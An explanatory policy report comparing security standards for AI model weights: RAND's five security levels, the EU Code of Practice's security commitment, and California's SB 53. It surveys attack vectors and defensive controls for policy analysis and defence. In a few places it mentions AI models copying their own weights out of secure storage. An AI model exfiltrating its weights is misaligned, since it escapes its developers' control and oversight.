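# Self-set and externally prescribed security standards for AI model weights, and what each says about due diligence

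## Model weights, security levels and the question of who sets the standard

Security standards for AI model weights are the laws, guidelines and company policies on how AI developers should protect their models from theft. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compared nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes for advanced AI, eight of which included security measures against unauthorised access.

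Most laws of this kind let the developer decide how much protection is enough. This makes the standard self-set, meaning that the regulated firm chooses the level of protection or the controls. Under a prescribed standard, someone else chooses them. A control is a single protective measure, such as encrypting stored weights or requiring two forms of login.

The difference between self-set and externally prescribed standards matters most after something has gone wrong. A court, a regulator or another country may then ask whether the developer, or the government that supervises it, took enough care. They need a benchmark to answer that, and people disagree about whether standards that firms write for themselves can provide one.

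### Why a copy of the weights is enough

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a model's weights as the mathematical parameters it uses to process inputs and generate outputs. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly in response to examples, until the model can recognise patterns and produce useful output. The EU Code of Practice, a set of commitments that AI developers can sign, calls weights "model parameters".

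Nearly all of the expense lies in producing a model's weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running a finished model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. At that price, GPT-4's reported training cost would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens.

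A thief who has the weights skips the data collection, research and computing that went into training. According to Nevo and colleagues, the thief then needs only the model's architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into, and the hardware to run it. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might infer it from them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a stolen training method helps only someone with the chips, data and engineers to use it, whereas a stolen weights file gives "immediate, deployable capability".

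Weights are also easier to defend than a developer's other secrets, which is another reason to focus on them. An engineer can memorise an architecture, and much training data comes from public sources. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so a large unauthorised transfer is easier to spot or block, and most staff can do their work through interfaces that never expose the whole file. The main difficulty is that customers expect the model to be online at all hours, which limits how far a developer can isolate it.

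A developer cannot take back a copy of its model's weights once someone else has it. The evidence comes largely from "open-weight" models, whose developers publish the weights on purpose. Hosting platforms can remove a file, but Bengio and colleagues noted that determined people will still find copies that others have stored or rehosted. A developer that hosts its own model can monitor use, revoke access, update safeguards or shut the service down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists all of these among the powers a developer loses when the weights are downloaded. The new holder can also alter the model and pass it on without the developer's knowledge, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes.

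All of this applies equally to a stolen copy, and theft may well be worse. Thieves can keep their copy secret, so the developer may never learn of it. They are also likely to get a better model, since closed models are on average more capable than open-weight ones. Bengio and colleagues warned that thieves could strip out the safeguards and would be free of the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that restrain a legitimate developer.

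It is hard to know how often model weights are stolen. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025. However, Nevo and colleagues cited press reports of leaks involving a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024, and concluded that at least one of these leading models, and perhaps both, had leaked irretrievably. The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence of good security because advanced intruders usually go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts whom Nevo and colleagues consulted also said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

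### RAND's five security levels

The usual benchmark for weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 by RAND, a US non-profit research organisation. Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts, including 14 who worked at leading AI companies and six government specialists in information security, so the benchmark already reflects a good deal of industry opinion.

*Securing AI Model Weights* identifies 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways an attacker could get closer to the weights, and sorts them into nine categories. Many are familiar from ordinary hacking, such as exploiting software whose owner has not installed an available fix, or tricking an employee into revealing a password. Some depend on a forgotten second copy of the weights in a less secure place, or on a compromised supplier. Others have little to do with computers, including bribery, extortion, getting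 an agent hired, an armed break-in and a military takeover. An attacker often needs only one open route, so heavy spending on software security does not make up for an engineer who takes bribes.

"Securing AI Model Weights" ranks attackers by resources in five categories, with budgets that grow by a factor of ten or a hundred from one category to the next. Each of the five security levels, SL1 to SL5, is defined by the strongest category of attacker that the protection should withstand. The levels are cumulative, so SL3 includes everything in SL1 and SL2.

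| Level | Strongest attacker it should withstand | Attacker's resources | Examples of the measures on RAND's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Best-effort encryption of weights; multifactor login; access logs |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only; encryption keys in a key management system; mandatory external security reviews |
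| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Restricted software interfaces to the weights; an insider-threat programme; two independent security layers |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state infrastructure | Isolated weight storage; hardware limits on the rate of output; four independent security layers |
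| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; eight independent security layers |

Feasibility scores link attackers to security measures. For each attack vector, the experts estimated how likely a single operation of each category would be to succeed against an average technology company with only basic security. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 per cent, and a score of 5 means more than 80 per cent. As a rule, a measure against an attack first appears at the lowest security level whose attacker scores above 1 for that attack.

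Bribery, for example, scores 1 for amateurs and professional opportunists but 4 for crime syndicates and insiders, so an insider-threat programme first appears in RAND's lists at SL3. Side-channel attacks, which pick up secrets from signals that a machine leaks, score 1 for the three weaker categories and 2 for a standard state operation, and protection against the simplest of them starts at SL4. However, Nevo and colleagues adjusted the lists over several rounds of consultation rather than applying the rule mechanically. The scores are a rough centre of expert opinion, not a calculated average.

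The definition of SL5 is weaker than those of the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, or most of them, while an SL5 system is one that "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 to be out of reach and expected that developers would probably need help from the national security community to achieve it. Work toward SL5 has since begun. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* sets out a design for running models under very strict isolation with proven technology, though with limited connectivity and fixed software. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposed a national effort to reach the top level.

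RAND reported significant agreement among experts on SL1 and SL2, some argument over the details of SL3, and basic disagreement about SL4 and SL5. Some experts thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some also insisted on cutting access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, which others found unnecessary or unworkable. A legal standard of care based on expert opinion would therefore be much easier to derive for protection against ordinary criminals than for protection against states.

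RAND's scale is not binding. RAND described its lists of measures as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and offered them to security teams as information for their own decisions. The scale links measures to their likely results but does not specify which level a given model needs, leaving that choice to others.

RAND's work has still become the common reference. The EU Code of Practice was drafted with reference to it, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* treats it as a blueprint. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) adopts its definition of the top level in a draft list of detailed controls, with contributions from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. Even under that draft, each developer decides which models need SL5 protection, and the stated aim is to let a developer activate that protection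 within six months of choosing to.

RAND extended the scale in July 2026. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the 2024 definitions of attackers and levels unchanged, renamed the levels for weights WSL1 to WSL5, and added a parallel set, ISL1 to ISL5, for research know-how. They suggested that a developer could reasonably aim for level 4 on its weights and level 2 on its know-how if it judged the weights to be the more likely target. They called the framework "descriptive rather than prescriptive". The older labels SL1 to SL5 remain in general use for weights.

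### What due diligence means

Due diligence requires the effort that a reasonable actor in the same position would make to prevent a harm, but not a guarantee that the harm will never happen. Whether a developer's weights have been stolen therefore does not settle whether it was diligent. To decide a case, a judge needs a benchmark level of effort to compare with what the developer did.

Two actors can owe such a duty, each under a different body of law. A developer owes it under national law, through a statute, a contract or the general law of negligence, and answers to regulators, customers or people who suffered harm. CSIS used the phrase in this sense when it said that California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to disclose "basic due diligence measures". Disclosure is a modest form of the duty, because a developer can meet it by truthfully publishing a weak security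 policy.

Under international law, a state owes due diligence to other states. The test is whether its government passed suitable laws, supervised the firms on its territory and enforced the rules, judged by the standard that international tribunals have developed in disputes over cross-border harm. If criminals copied a model from a developer in one country and used it to attack hospitals in another, a court in the first country might find that the developer neglected basic controls. The second country's complaint against the first would depend on whether the first government had done what a reasonable government would do about developers of that kind. How careful the firm was does not establish whether its government was diligent.

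The two duties overlap when a government's law tells developers to choose their own level of protection. The government can then cite the law as proof of its effort, but the developers decide what the law requires of them. A tribunal might treat their policies as evidence of what diligence requires if the policies are similar and reasonably strict, but it could learn little from policies that differ widely. Bengio and colleagues found wide differences in early 2026, when some developers had committed to securing their weights against crime syndicates and insiders and others had made no public security commitment.

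### Four decisions inside every standard

RAND observed in 2024 that general cybersecurity frameworks have moved away from fixed levels and towards letting each organisation define its own needs. As a result, organisations can reach "wildly different conceptions" of what robust security takes. That may be acceptable when a firm risks only its own money, but it becomes a problem when a failure would harm society at large. Rigid rules also carry a risk, because a firm may attend to the listed requirements and overlook the weaknesses particular to its systems.

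A security standard involves at least four separate decisions, and different people can make each one, so the division into self-set and prescribed standards is too simple.

A firm sets its security goal by deciding which attackers it means to stop, and this determines how ambitious its protection is. RAND's levels are a ready-made set of such goals. There is a good case for taking this decision away from the firm, because governments hold classified intelligence about attackers that developers lack, and the public suffers much of the harm if the firm sets its goal too low.

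The firm has the stronger claim to choose the controls that put that goal into practice, since it knows its own systems and cannot safely reveal everything about them to outsiders. But Nevo and colleagues cautioned that one security team's idiosyncratic view could have consequences far beyond its own company.

Someone must also check that the controls exist and work, whether that is the firm itself, an outside auditor or a regulator. US states already differ on the broader question of whether AI developers must be independently evaluated. CSIS found that California leaves such evaluation optional, while Illinois has made it mandatory.

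The last decision is what follows a failure, which could be nothing, a duty to report or repair, fines, damages or a halt to the model's release.

The encryption of stored weights is a small example that shows the four coming apart.

| Decision | If the firm decides | If someone else decides |
|---|---|---|
| Which attackers to stop | The firm names the attackers that its encryption should defeat | A law names them, for instance crime syndicates and insiders |
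| Which controls to use | The firm chooses whether and how to encrypt | A law demands encryption, with every key in a key management system |
| Who checks | The firm's own staff review how it handles keys | An outside auditor or a regulator inspects the keys and access records |
| What follows a failure | The firm chooses whether to repair the fault and whom to tell | A regulator or court orders repairs, a fine or damages |

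A law could require every developer to encrypt its stored weights and hold all the keys in a key management system, software that stores keys separately and records who uses them, but let each developer set its own security goal by naming the attackers it wants to stop. An inspector could verify compliance quickly, but a developer worried only about amateurs would pass as easily as one worried about foreign intelligence services. The encryption would do little against a bribed engineer whose job already gives her access to the decrypted weights. On RAND's scale, holding keys in a key management system is an SL2 measure, while a programme against insiders first appears at SL3.

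The law could instead name crime syndicates and insiders as the attackers to stop and leave the choice of controls to the developer. This goal is far more demanding, and a developer that only encrypts its files would probably not meet it. Compliance is also much harder to check, because an inspector has to judge whether the measures together would stop a skilled attacker, and RAND's experts did not fully agree on what SL3 requires. After a theft, the developer could plausibly argue that its choice of controls had been reasonable.

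The first law would give a court a precise but low benchmark for due diligence, while the second would give it a higher one that is open to argument. Neither law specifies who checks compliance or what the penalty is for failing, and a strict rule without inspection or enforcement may change a developer's conduct less than a loose one backed by an active regulator.

There are two opposing views on whether the standards that firms set for themselves can fill the gap. The first is that these standards converge on a benchmark that courts and governments can use, because developers face similar attackers, use the same scale and can read one another's published policies. The second is that security is expensive and competition is fierce, so each developer cuts its protection to match its rivals until all of them are at the level of the least careful firm.

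## The EU Code of Practice

Article 55(1) of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for each model and its physical infrastructure. It does not define "adequate", which leaves the required protection for model weights almost completely unspecified. The duty applies to models "with systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm to public health, safety or society as a whole.

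Independent experts wrote the Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, lists 25 security objectives and at least one measure for each. This makes the EU regime much more prescriptive than Article 55 alone would suggest.

The European Commission, on its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, describes the Code as a voluntary tool that the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed as adequate for showing compliance with the Act. Developers that do not sign have the same legal duties but, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, may show compliance by other appropriate methods.

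The Commission promises signatories to the Code less paperwork and more legal certainty, and *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that they could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. However, a regulator could accept that a developer had kept every commitment in the Code and still find its security inadequate under Article 55. For a court that needs a benchmark of due diligence, the Code is therefore strong evidence of what the EU considers adequate, but following it is not conclusive proof of due diligence.

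### The security goal

Commitment 6 of the Code, on security, requires signatories to keep the risks from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release acceptable from the model's development until they publish or securely delete its weights. Each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. It must include a safety margin and justify the criteria to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI.

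Under Measure 6.1, the developer writes a security goal that names the attackers its protection is meant to stop. The goal must include outside attackers who do not work for a state, insiders, and "other expected threat actors". The Code's glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum, so a developer can add to this list but not shorten it.

The glossary also describes the outside attackers as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, with substantial attack infrastructure but no prior access to the target. This is almost exactly the criminal group that RAND uses to define SL3. The Code's broad definition of insiders covers senior managers, researchers, disgruntled employees and infiltrators, as well as accidental leaks and AI models that copy their own weights out of secure storage. RAND also places insiders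 at SL3, so the Code's minimum goal closely resembles SL3, although the measure does not mention SL3.

The Code's security goal does not name state attackers and can cover them only as "other expected threat actors". A developer must take account of its models' current and expected capabilities, so the maker of a leading model would struggle to argue that no foreign intelligence service was interested in it. But unlike RAND's SL4 and SL5, the Code does not distinguish routine state operations from top-priority ones. The EU has therefore prescribed the lower part of the security goal and left each developer to set the upper part.

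The Code also does not specify how reliably the security measures must work. RAND describes an SL3 system as one that can probably thwart its attackers, while the Code requires only measures "intended to protect against" them. Two developers could therefore name the same attackers but accept quite different chances of failure, as long as each meets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

### The 25 objectives

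Measure 6.2 requires the developer to put in place appropriate protections that meet its goal, including those in Appendix 4, which has five parts.

| Part of Appendix 4 | Objectives | Examples of the named measures |
|---|---|---|
| General security | 4 | Multifactor login; filtering of suspicious email; rules on removable media; regular software updates |
| Protection of unreleased weights | 6 | A register of every stored copy; alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device; encryption with at least 256-bit security |
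| Software interfaces to the weights | 4 | Access permissions checked at least every six months; security reviews of interface code; limits on the rate of output |
| Insider threats | 4 | Background checks; staff training; isolated environments for running models; checks for tampering with training data |
| Security assurance | 7 | Independent reviews; staged attacks by testers; rewards for reporting flaws; integrity tests for staff; intrusion detection |

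The Code sets six objectives for protecting unreleased weights. The developer must know where every copy is, encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and decrypt them only for legitimate use, into memory that loses its contents when powered off. While the model is running, the Code calls for confidential computing, which uses special hardware to shield data from other software on the same machine. The developer must also limit physical access to the data centre to staff who need it, and regularly inspect the site for unauthorised people or devices.

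An inspector could check many of these measures fairly easily. They could ask to see the register of copies, and access logs should show whether anyone reviewed permissions in the past six months. But only the encryption strength and the six-month check have a numerical minimum. The Code also requires developers to carry out "frequent" staged attacks and "periodic" integrity tests, and to limit the number of people with less restricted access to the weights, but it gives no figures for these. A developer could claim to have limited such access whether it allowed 20 people or 500. RAND's experts could not agree on a limit.

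Developers may also phase in the measures as a model becomes more capable. This makes sense for an early training run whose weights are of little use to a thief. A missing measure therefore does not by itself prove a breach, because the developer can argue that the model had not yet reached the stage that required it.

### Replacing a listed measure

The appendix works on a comply-or-explain basis. A developer must meet the objectives but may replace a named measure, for instance because it does not suit the company's organisation or computer systems, as long as the replacement achieves the same objective.

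One objective in the Code is to prevent unauthorised access to weights in storage and in transit. The measure listed for it is encryption with at least 256-bit security, with the keys held on a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip inside an individual computer. A developer that runs its model on thousands of rented servers might prefer to keep the keys in a few central hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices that release keys to approved machines over a network.

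The developer is changing only where it keeps the keys, so its encryption would stay at 256 bits. It would have to show that the central devices prevent the same kinds of access. A thief who stole a disk or intercepted a transfer would still have only encrypted data. But an intruder who took over an approved server could request a key from the central device, and one compromised device might unlock many copies. The developer would need to restrict which machines can request keys, record every request and use a different key for each copy.

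A developer would also have to test the arrangement against its own security goal. Central storage might withstand ten criminals but not an intelligence service, so a developer that had named states as expected attackers would need stronger evidence that the substitution was adequate than one that had not.

Measure 7.3 requires the developer to explain all this in its Model Report, which it prepares for the AI Office before placing a model on the market. The Model Report must set out the security goal, the measures in place and how they meet the goal, including how far they align with international standards or other guidance. RAND's report is the only example of such guidance in the measure. For each substitution, the developer must justify how the alternative achieves the objective. Under Measure 7.4, it must also supply any available reports from independent security reviews, subject to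 confidentiality.

Armed guards at a data centre clearly could not replace encryption, because they do not protect weights travelling between sites. A developer that used 128-bit encryption would have a better case, since trying every possible 128-bit key is already beyond any known computer. A developer can therefore depart from even the Code's most exact figure if it can justify the alternative.

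The Code does not require the AI Office to approve a substitution in advance. The developer normally submits the full Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, but the AI Office can allow up to 15 more business days if it believes the developer is acting in good faith. In the meantime the developer files an interim report, which does not have to include the section on security. A model could therefore be on the market before any official has read the developer's reasons for departing from the list.

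The explanations are also largely hidden from everyone else. Developers publish only summaries, and only when needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they remove details that would weaken security or reveal sensitive commercial information. This secrecy is reasonable, but it limits the Code's use as an international benchmark. A court in another country can read the 25 objectives but would not ordinarily know which substitutes the AI Office had accepted.

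### How much room "as appropriate" leaves

Five of the 25 measures include the words "as appropriate". They concern encryption, confidential computing, independent security reviews, staged attacks and rewards for reporting flaws. The objective for independent reviews also applies only if the developer's own expertise is inadequate. A company that overrates its security team may need an outside review most, but could conclude that it doesn't need one.

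The Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. A developer therefore could not justify a weak measure simply because it was cheap. One of the Code's recitals, the introductory statements that guide its interpretation, adds that appropriate measures will "often" require at least the state of the art. The exception is where a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk, which is hard to show for a powerful model.

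A developer could still argue that the recital does not bind it to the state of the art on security, because the recital is qualified by "often". The Code's measures on evaluating models and estimating risk also include theworda "at least state-of-the-art", whereas Measure 6.2 calls only for "appropriate" security, and the contrast looks deliberate. However, signatories accept that the whole chapter should be read in light of its purpose of reducing systemic risk, and they must record why they relied on a best practice, a state-of-the-art method or a newer one. A developer that left out a protection its main competitors used would probably have difficulty calling its security appropriate, but one that fell behind only the very best would have a reasonable defence.

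The choice between best practice and the state of the art affects who sets the benchmark. The Code defines best practice as the methods that developers of these models accept as the best available. If those developers all became comfortable with modest security, best practice might become modest too. The state of the art is the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice, so a single careful company or research group could raise expectations for the whole industry. The recital therefore makes it harder for the least careful firm to set the benchmark, at least where the AI Office is willing to apply it.

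### The exemption for models weaker than a public one

Commitment 6 does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This is probably because a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free. Strict protection for such a model would cost the developer money and do little to keep dangerous capabilities from people who would misuse them.

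The exemption makes one company's duty depend on what others do. If a developer keeps its model's weights private and a competitor then publishes the weights of a stronger model, the developer's obligations for its own model under Commitment 6 end, even though neither that model nor its security has changed. The competitor does not have to be a signatory or operate in Europe. The Code's wording may not even require the publication to be deliberate. If thieves stole a leading model's weights and posted them online, the weights would arguably be "publicly available for download", which could end the duty for every company with a weaker model.

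The exemption does not let the least careful firm set the standard, because a competitor that stores its weights badly has no effect on anyone else's duty unless those weights become public. A model that is better than every public one does not qualify, so the most valuable models must still meet the standard. The exemption mainly affects older models and companies some distance behind the leaders, and it will apply to more of them as public models improve.

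The Code does not define "inferior". A model might be worse than a public one at writing software but better at designing dangerous chemicals, and a single overall score would hide the difference. Elsewhere, the Code lets a developer reduce some of its other duties by showing that a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the model must score no higher than the reference model on all relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and no materially different risk scenario can be foreseeable. The exemption in Commitment 6 has no comparable test. Given the Code's purpose, the most sensible reading is that the public model must be at least as strong in every capability that creates a systemic risk, though a developer could argue for a looser one.

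The exemption removes Appendix 4's protections against sabotage, including tampering with training data, as well as those against theft. Someone who secretly altered a widely used model could harm its users even if a better model was available to download. Article 55 still applies to a model with systemic risk, so the AI Office could perhaps ask for protection against sabotage on that basis.

### How the SL3 floor disappeared

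The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) committed signatories to meeting "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent" and to achieving higher goals such as SL4 or SL5. The final Code sets no RAND level. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, based the first version of its template for developers' safety frameworks on the third draft. The current version, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), draws mainly on the final Code.

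Industry had pressed for looser security rules before the third draft appeared. The second draft, from December 2024, contained detailed measures for stored weights and for the software interfaces that reach them. In *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, a group of model developers called for both measures to be deleted. They argued that the law already protects weights as intellectual property, that the controls were untested, and that revealing where a company stores its weights could create a security risk. They also objected to a rule that developers keep weights on dedicated devices, and preferred "outcome-based security goals".

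Another industry paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, also called the security rules overly prescriptive. It asked for the rules to rely where possible on existing technical standards from bodies such as ISO and the US standards agency NIST.

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) opened the last round of comments on 11 March 2025, with a deadline of 30 March. In that round, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* proposed merging the security commitment with overlapping commitments, but did not object to SL3.

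None of these three papers explains why the SL3 minimum was removed. Two of them recommended that the Code state outcomes and leave the controls to developers. A requirement to reach SL3 "or equivalent" fits that recommendation fairly well, since it sets a goal and allows different ways of meeting it. The final text instead dropped the named level and kept a long list of controls, although it lets developers replace them.

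Other changes match the industry's complaints more closely. The third draft covered weights together with "associated assets", including training data, code and algorithmic insights. The position paper had called "algorithmic insights" an unclear concept, and the final commitment omits them. The developers had also objected to a future requirement for confidential computing "once available and practical", and the final appendix includes it only "as appropriate". These changes suggest, but do not prove, that the lobbying had some influence.

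The final Code drops the SL3 floor, but its glossary still describes almost the same attackers, which limits the effect of the change. The Code no longer has an outside reference point for checking whether a developer has done enough to stop those attackers, or an explicit push towards SL4 and SL5. The third draft also committed signatories to "state-of-the-art" security measures, but the final version moved that phrase from the security commitment to a recital.

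Critics disagreed about whether the Code was too strict or too lenient. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, said the third draft consolidated companies' existing practices without setting a higher standard. CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, still found the final text too prescriptive, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. IAPP also reported complaints from members of the European Parliament that nobody had consulted them on late changes, while developers had reportedly received the full draft.

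### Who has signed

The Commission's list names 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. This is fewer than the roughly 26 early signatories that Euronews (2025) reported on 1 August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has the same security commitments as the others but must demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright in another way. Not every signatory has security obligations, because that chapter is relevant only to the few companies that develop models with systemic risk.

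Meta refused to sign. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the AI Act, as Euronews (2025) reported in July. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are also not on the list of signatories. All three companies have published the weights of powerful models, so non-signatories can trigger the exemption for signatories.

Developers that refuse to sign the Code still have the duty in Article 55, and the Code may influence them anyway. Mätzler wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects developers either to have signed or to be complying with the three chapters in some other way. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers before the EU authorities, so this is informed interpretation, not official policy. If it is correct, the Code is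 becoming the benchmark for every developer that sells advanced models in Europe, including those that did not sign.

Signatories have also set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently. Companies and officials could use it to agree on what "frequent" testing or "appropriate" encryption means. Such agreement would support the view that self-set standards converge, although the companies would be helping to define the standard the AI Office holds them to.

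### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties in Article 55 took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, the date in the original timetable. Under that timetable, developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

The Commission can now demand documents under Article 91 of the Act, evaluate models itself under Article 92 and request corrective measures under Article 93. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market and fine its developer up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. A developer therefore risks penalties for inadequate security even though it wrote part of its own security goal.

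Signatories must also report thefts. If a model's involvement leads to a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes someone copying its weights out of secure storage, the developer must normally send the AI Office an initial report within five days of learning of that involvement. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Under the Code, reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing.

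The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent humans or AI from stealing their models (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The requests came a few weeks after several widely reported security incidents at AI companies.

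Virkkunen did not name the recipients. She said some developers of the most advanced models had received requests, but others had not, because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can issue a second one and then fine the company for failing to answer. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

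The AI Office cannot determine how much security is enough from access to company records alone. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that the Office is enforcing rules whose key terms still depend partly on developers' own criteria. It proposes a public taxonomy that would expose the choices behind safety claims without dictating them. For weight security, the taxonomy might show which attackers each developer had decided not to plan for. Hungary has proposed going further and placing EU safety teams inside the leading companies.

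Official guidance could also make the Code more specific. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) examines Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. It analyses the commitment's wording and purpose, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries and gives recommendations that include a detailed checklist. Similar guidance on Commitment 6 could specify when a developer should expect state attackers, how many people may have access to the weights and what counts as an inferior model.

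## The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires large AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover ten items, one of which is the developer's "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights". SB 53 does not set a level of protection, and it has no counterpart to the EU Code's 25 security objectives or minimum list of attackers. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

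### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material changes.

Only "large" developers, meaning those that had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including affiliates, have to publish a framework. A start-up with revenue of $200 million could train a frontier model without telling the public how it protects the weights, even though they would be just as valuable to a thief as a large developer's. It would still have to publish basic facts about the model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California's legislature acknowledged that smaller companies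 might one day pose enough risk to need further legislation. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

The item on weights covers unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties", so a framework has to address both sabotage and theft, whether by insiders or outsiders. It is less clear whether an AI model that copies its own weights counts as an internal party. The EU Code expressly includes that case.

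SB 53 does not define "unreleased" either. The better reading is probably that weights are unreleased as long as the developer keeps the file to itself, because SB 53 has a separate term, "deploy", for making a model available to others, and the legislature did not use it here. A developer might still argue that selling access to a model releases it, which would leave the weights of its commercial models outside the rule.

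A developer may redact its published framework where necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. It must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but nobody has to approve the change.

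The duty to report incidents covers few thefts of model weights. A developer must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if it finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Unauthorised access to or copying of weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a criminal group stole a model and used it to write malicious software, the developer would usually not have to report the theft until someone was hurt or the damage reached a catastrophic scale. Under the EU Code, the theft alone would normally require a report within five days.

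SB 53 also protects whistleblowing by employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably includes many of the staff who guard weights. For this purpose, the definition of an incident extends to thefts that damage property. These employees can report to the Attorney General if they reasonably believe that the developer has broken the law, or that a catastrophic risk from its activities poses a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety.

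A federal standard can replace only SB 53's duty to report incidents, not the framework or its item on weights. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer that chooses to follow the designated federal rules complies with California's reporting rules by meeting them, and breaks California law if it fails to. However, SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

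Only the Attorney General can seek penalties, which depend on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. That maximum is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. The EU's maximum fine is many times higher.

### Why a breach depends on the firm's own text

A large developer risks a penalty under SB 53 if it:

- fails to publish or send a required document that complies with the law;
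- makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its framework;
- fails to report an incident;
- fails to comply with its own framework.

The list includes neither inadequate security nor the loss of the weights. After a theft, the Attorney General would have to show that the developer had not followed its published text or had misdescribed what it was doing. Of the four decisions in every standard, the developer chooses which attackers to defend against and which controls to use, and the state decides the consequences of a failure. SB 53 does not make anyone responsible for regular checks.

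SB 53 sets some minimum content for a framework by defining it as documented "technical and organizational protocols" for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, through certain dangerous acts by a model. Catastrophic risks include those that arise from how a developer stores a model. The Attorney General could therefore argue that a document with almost nothing on storage does not meet the law's definition of a framework.

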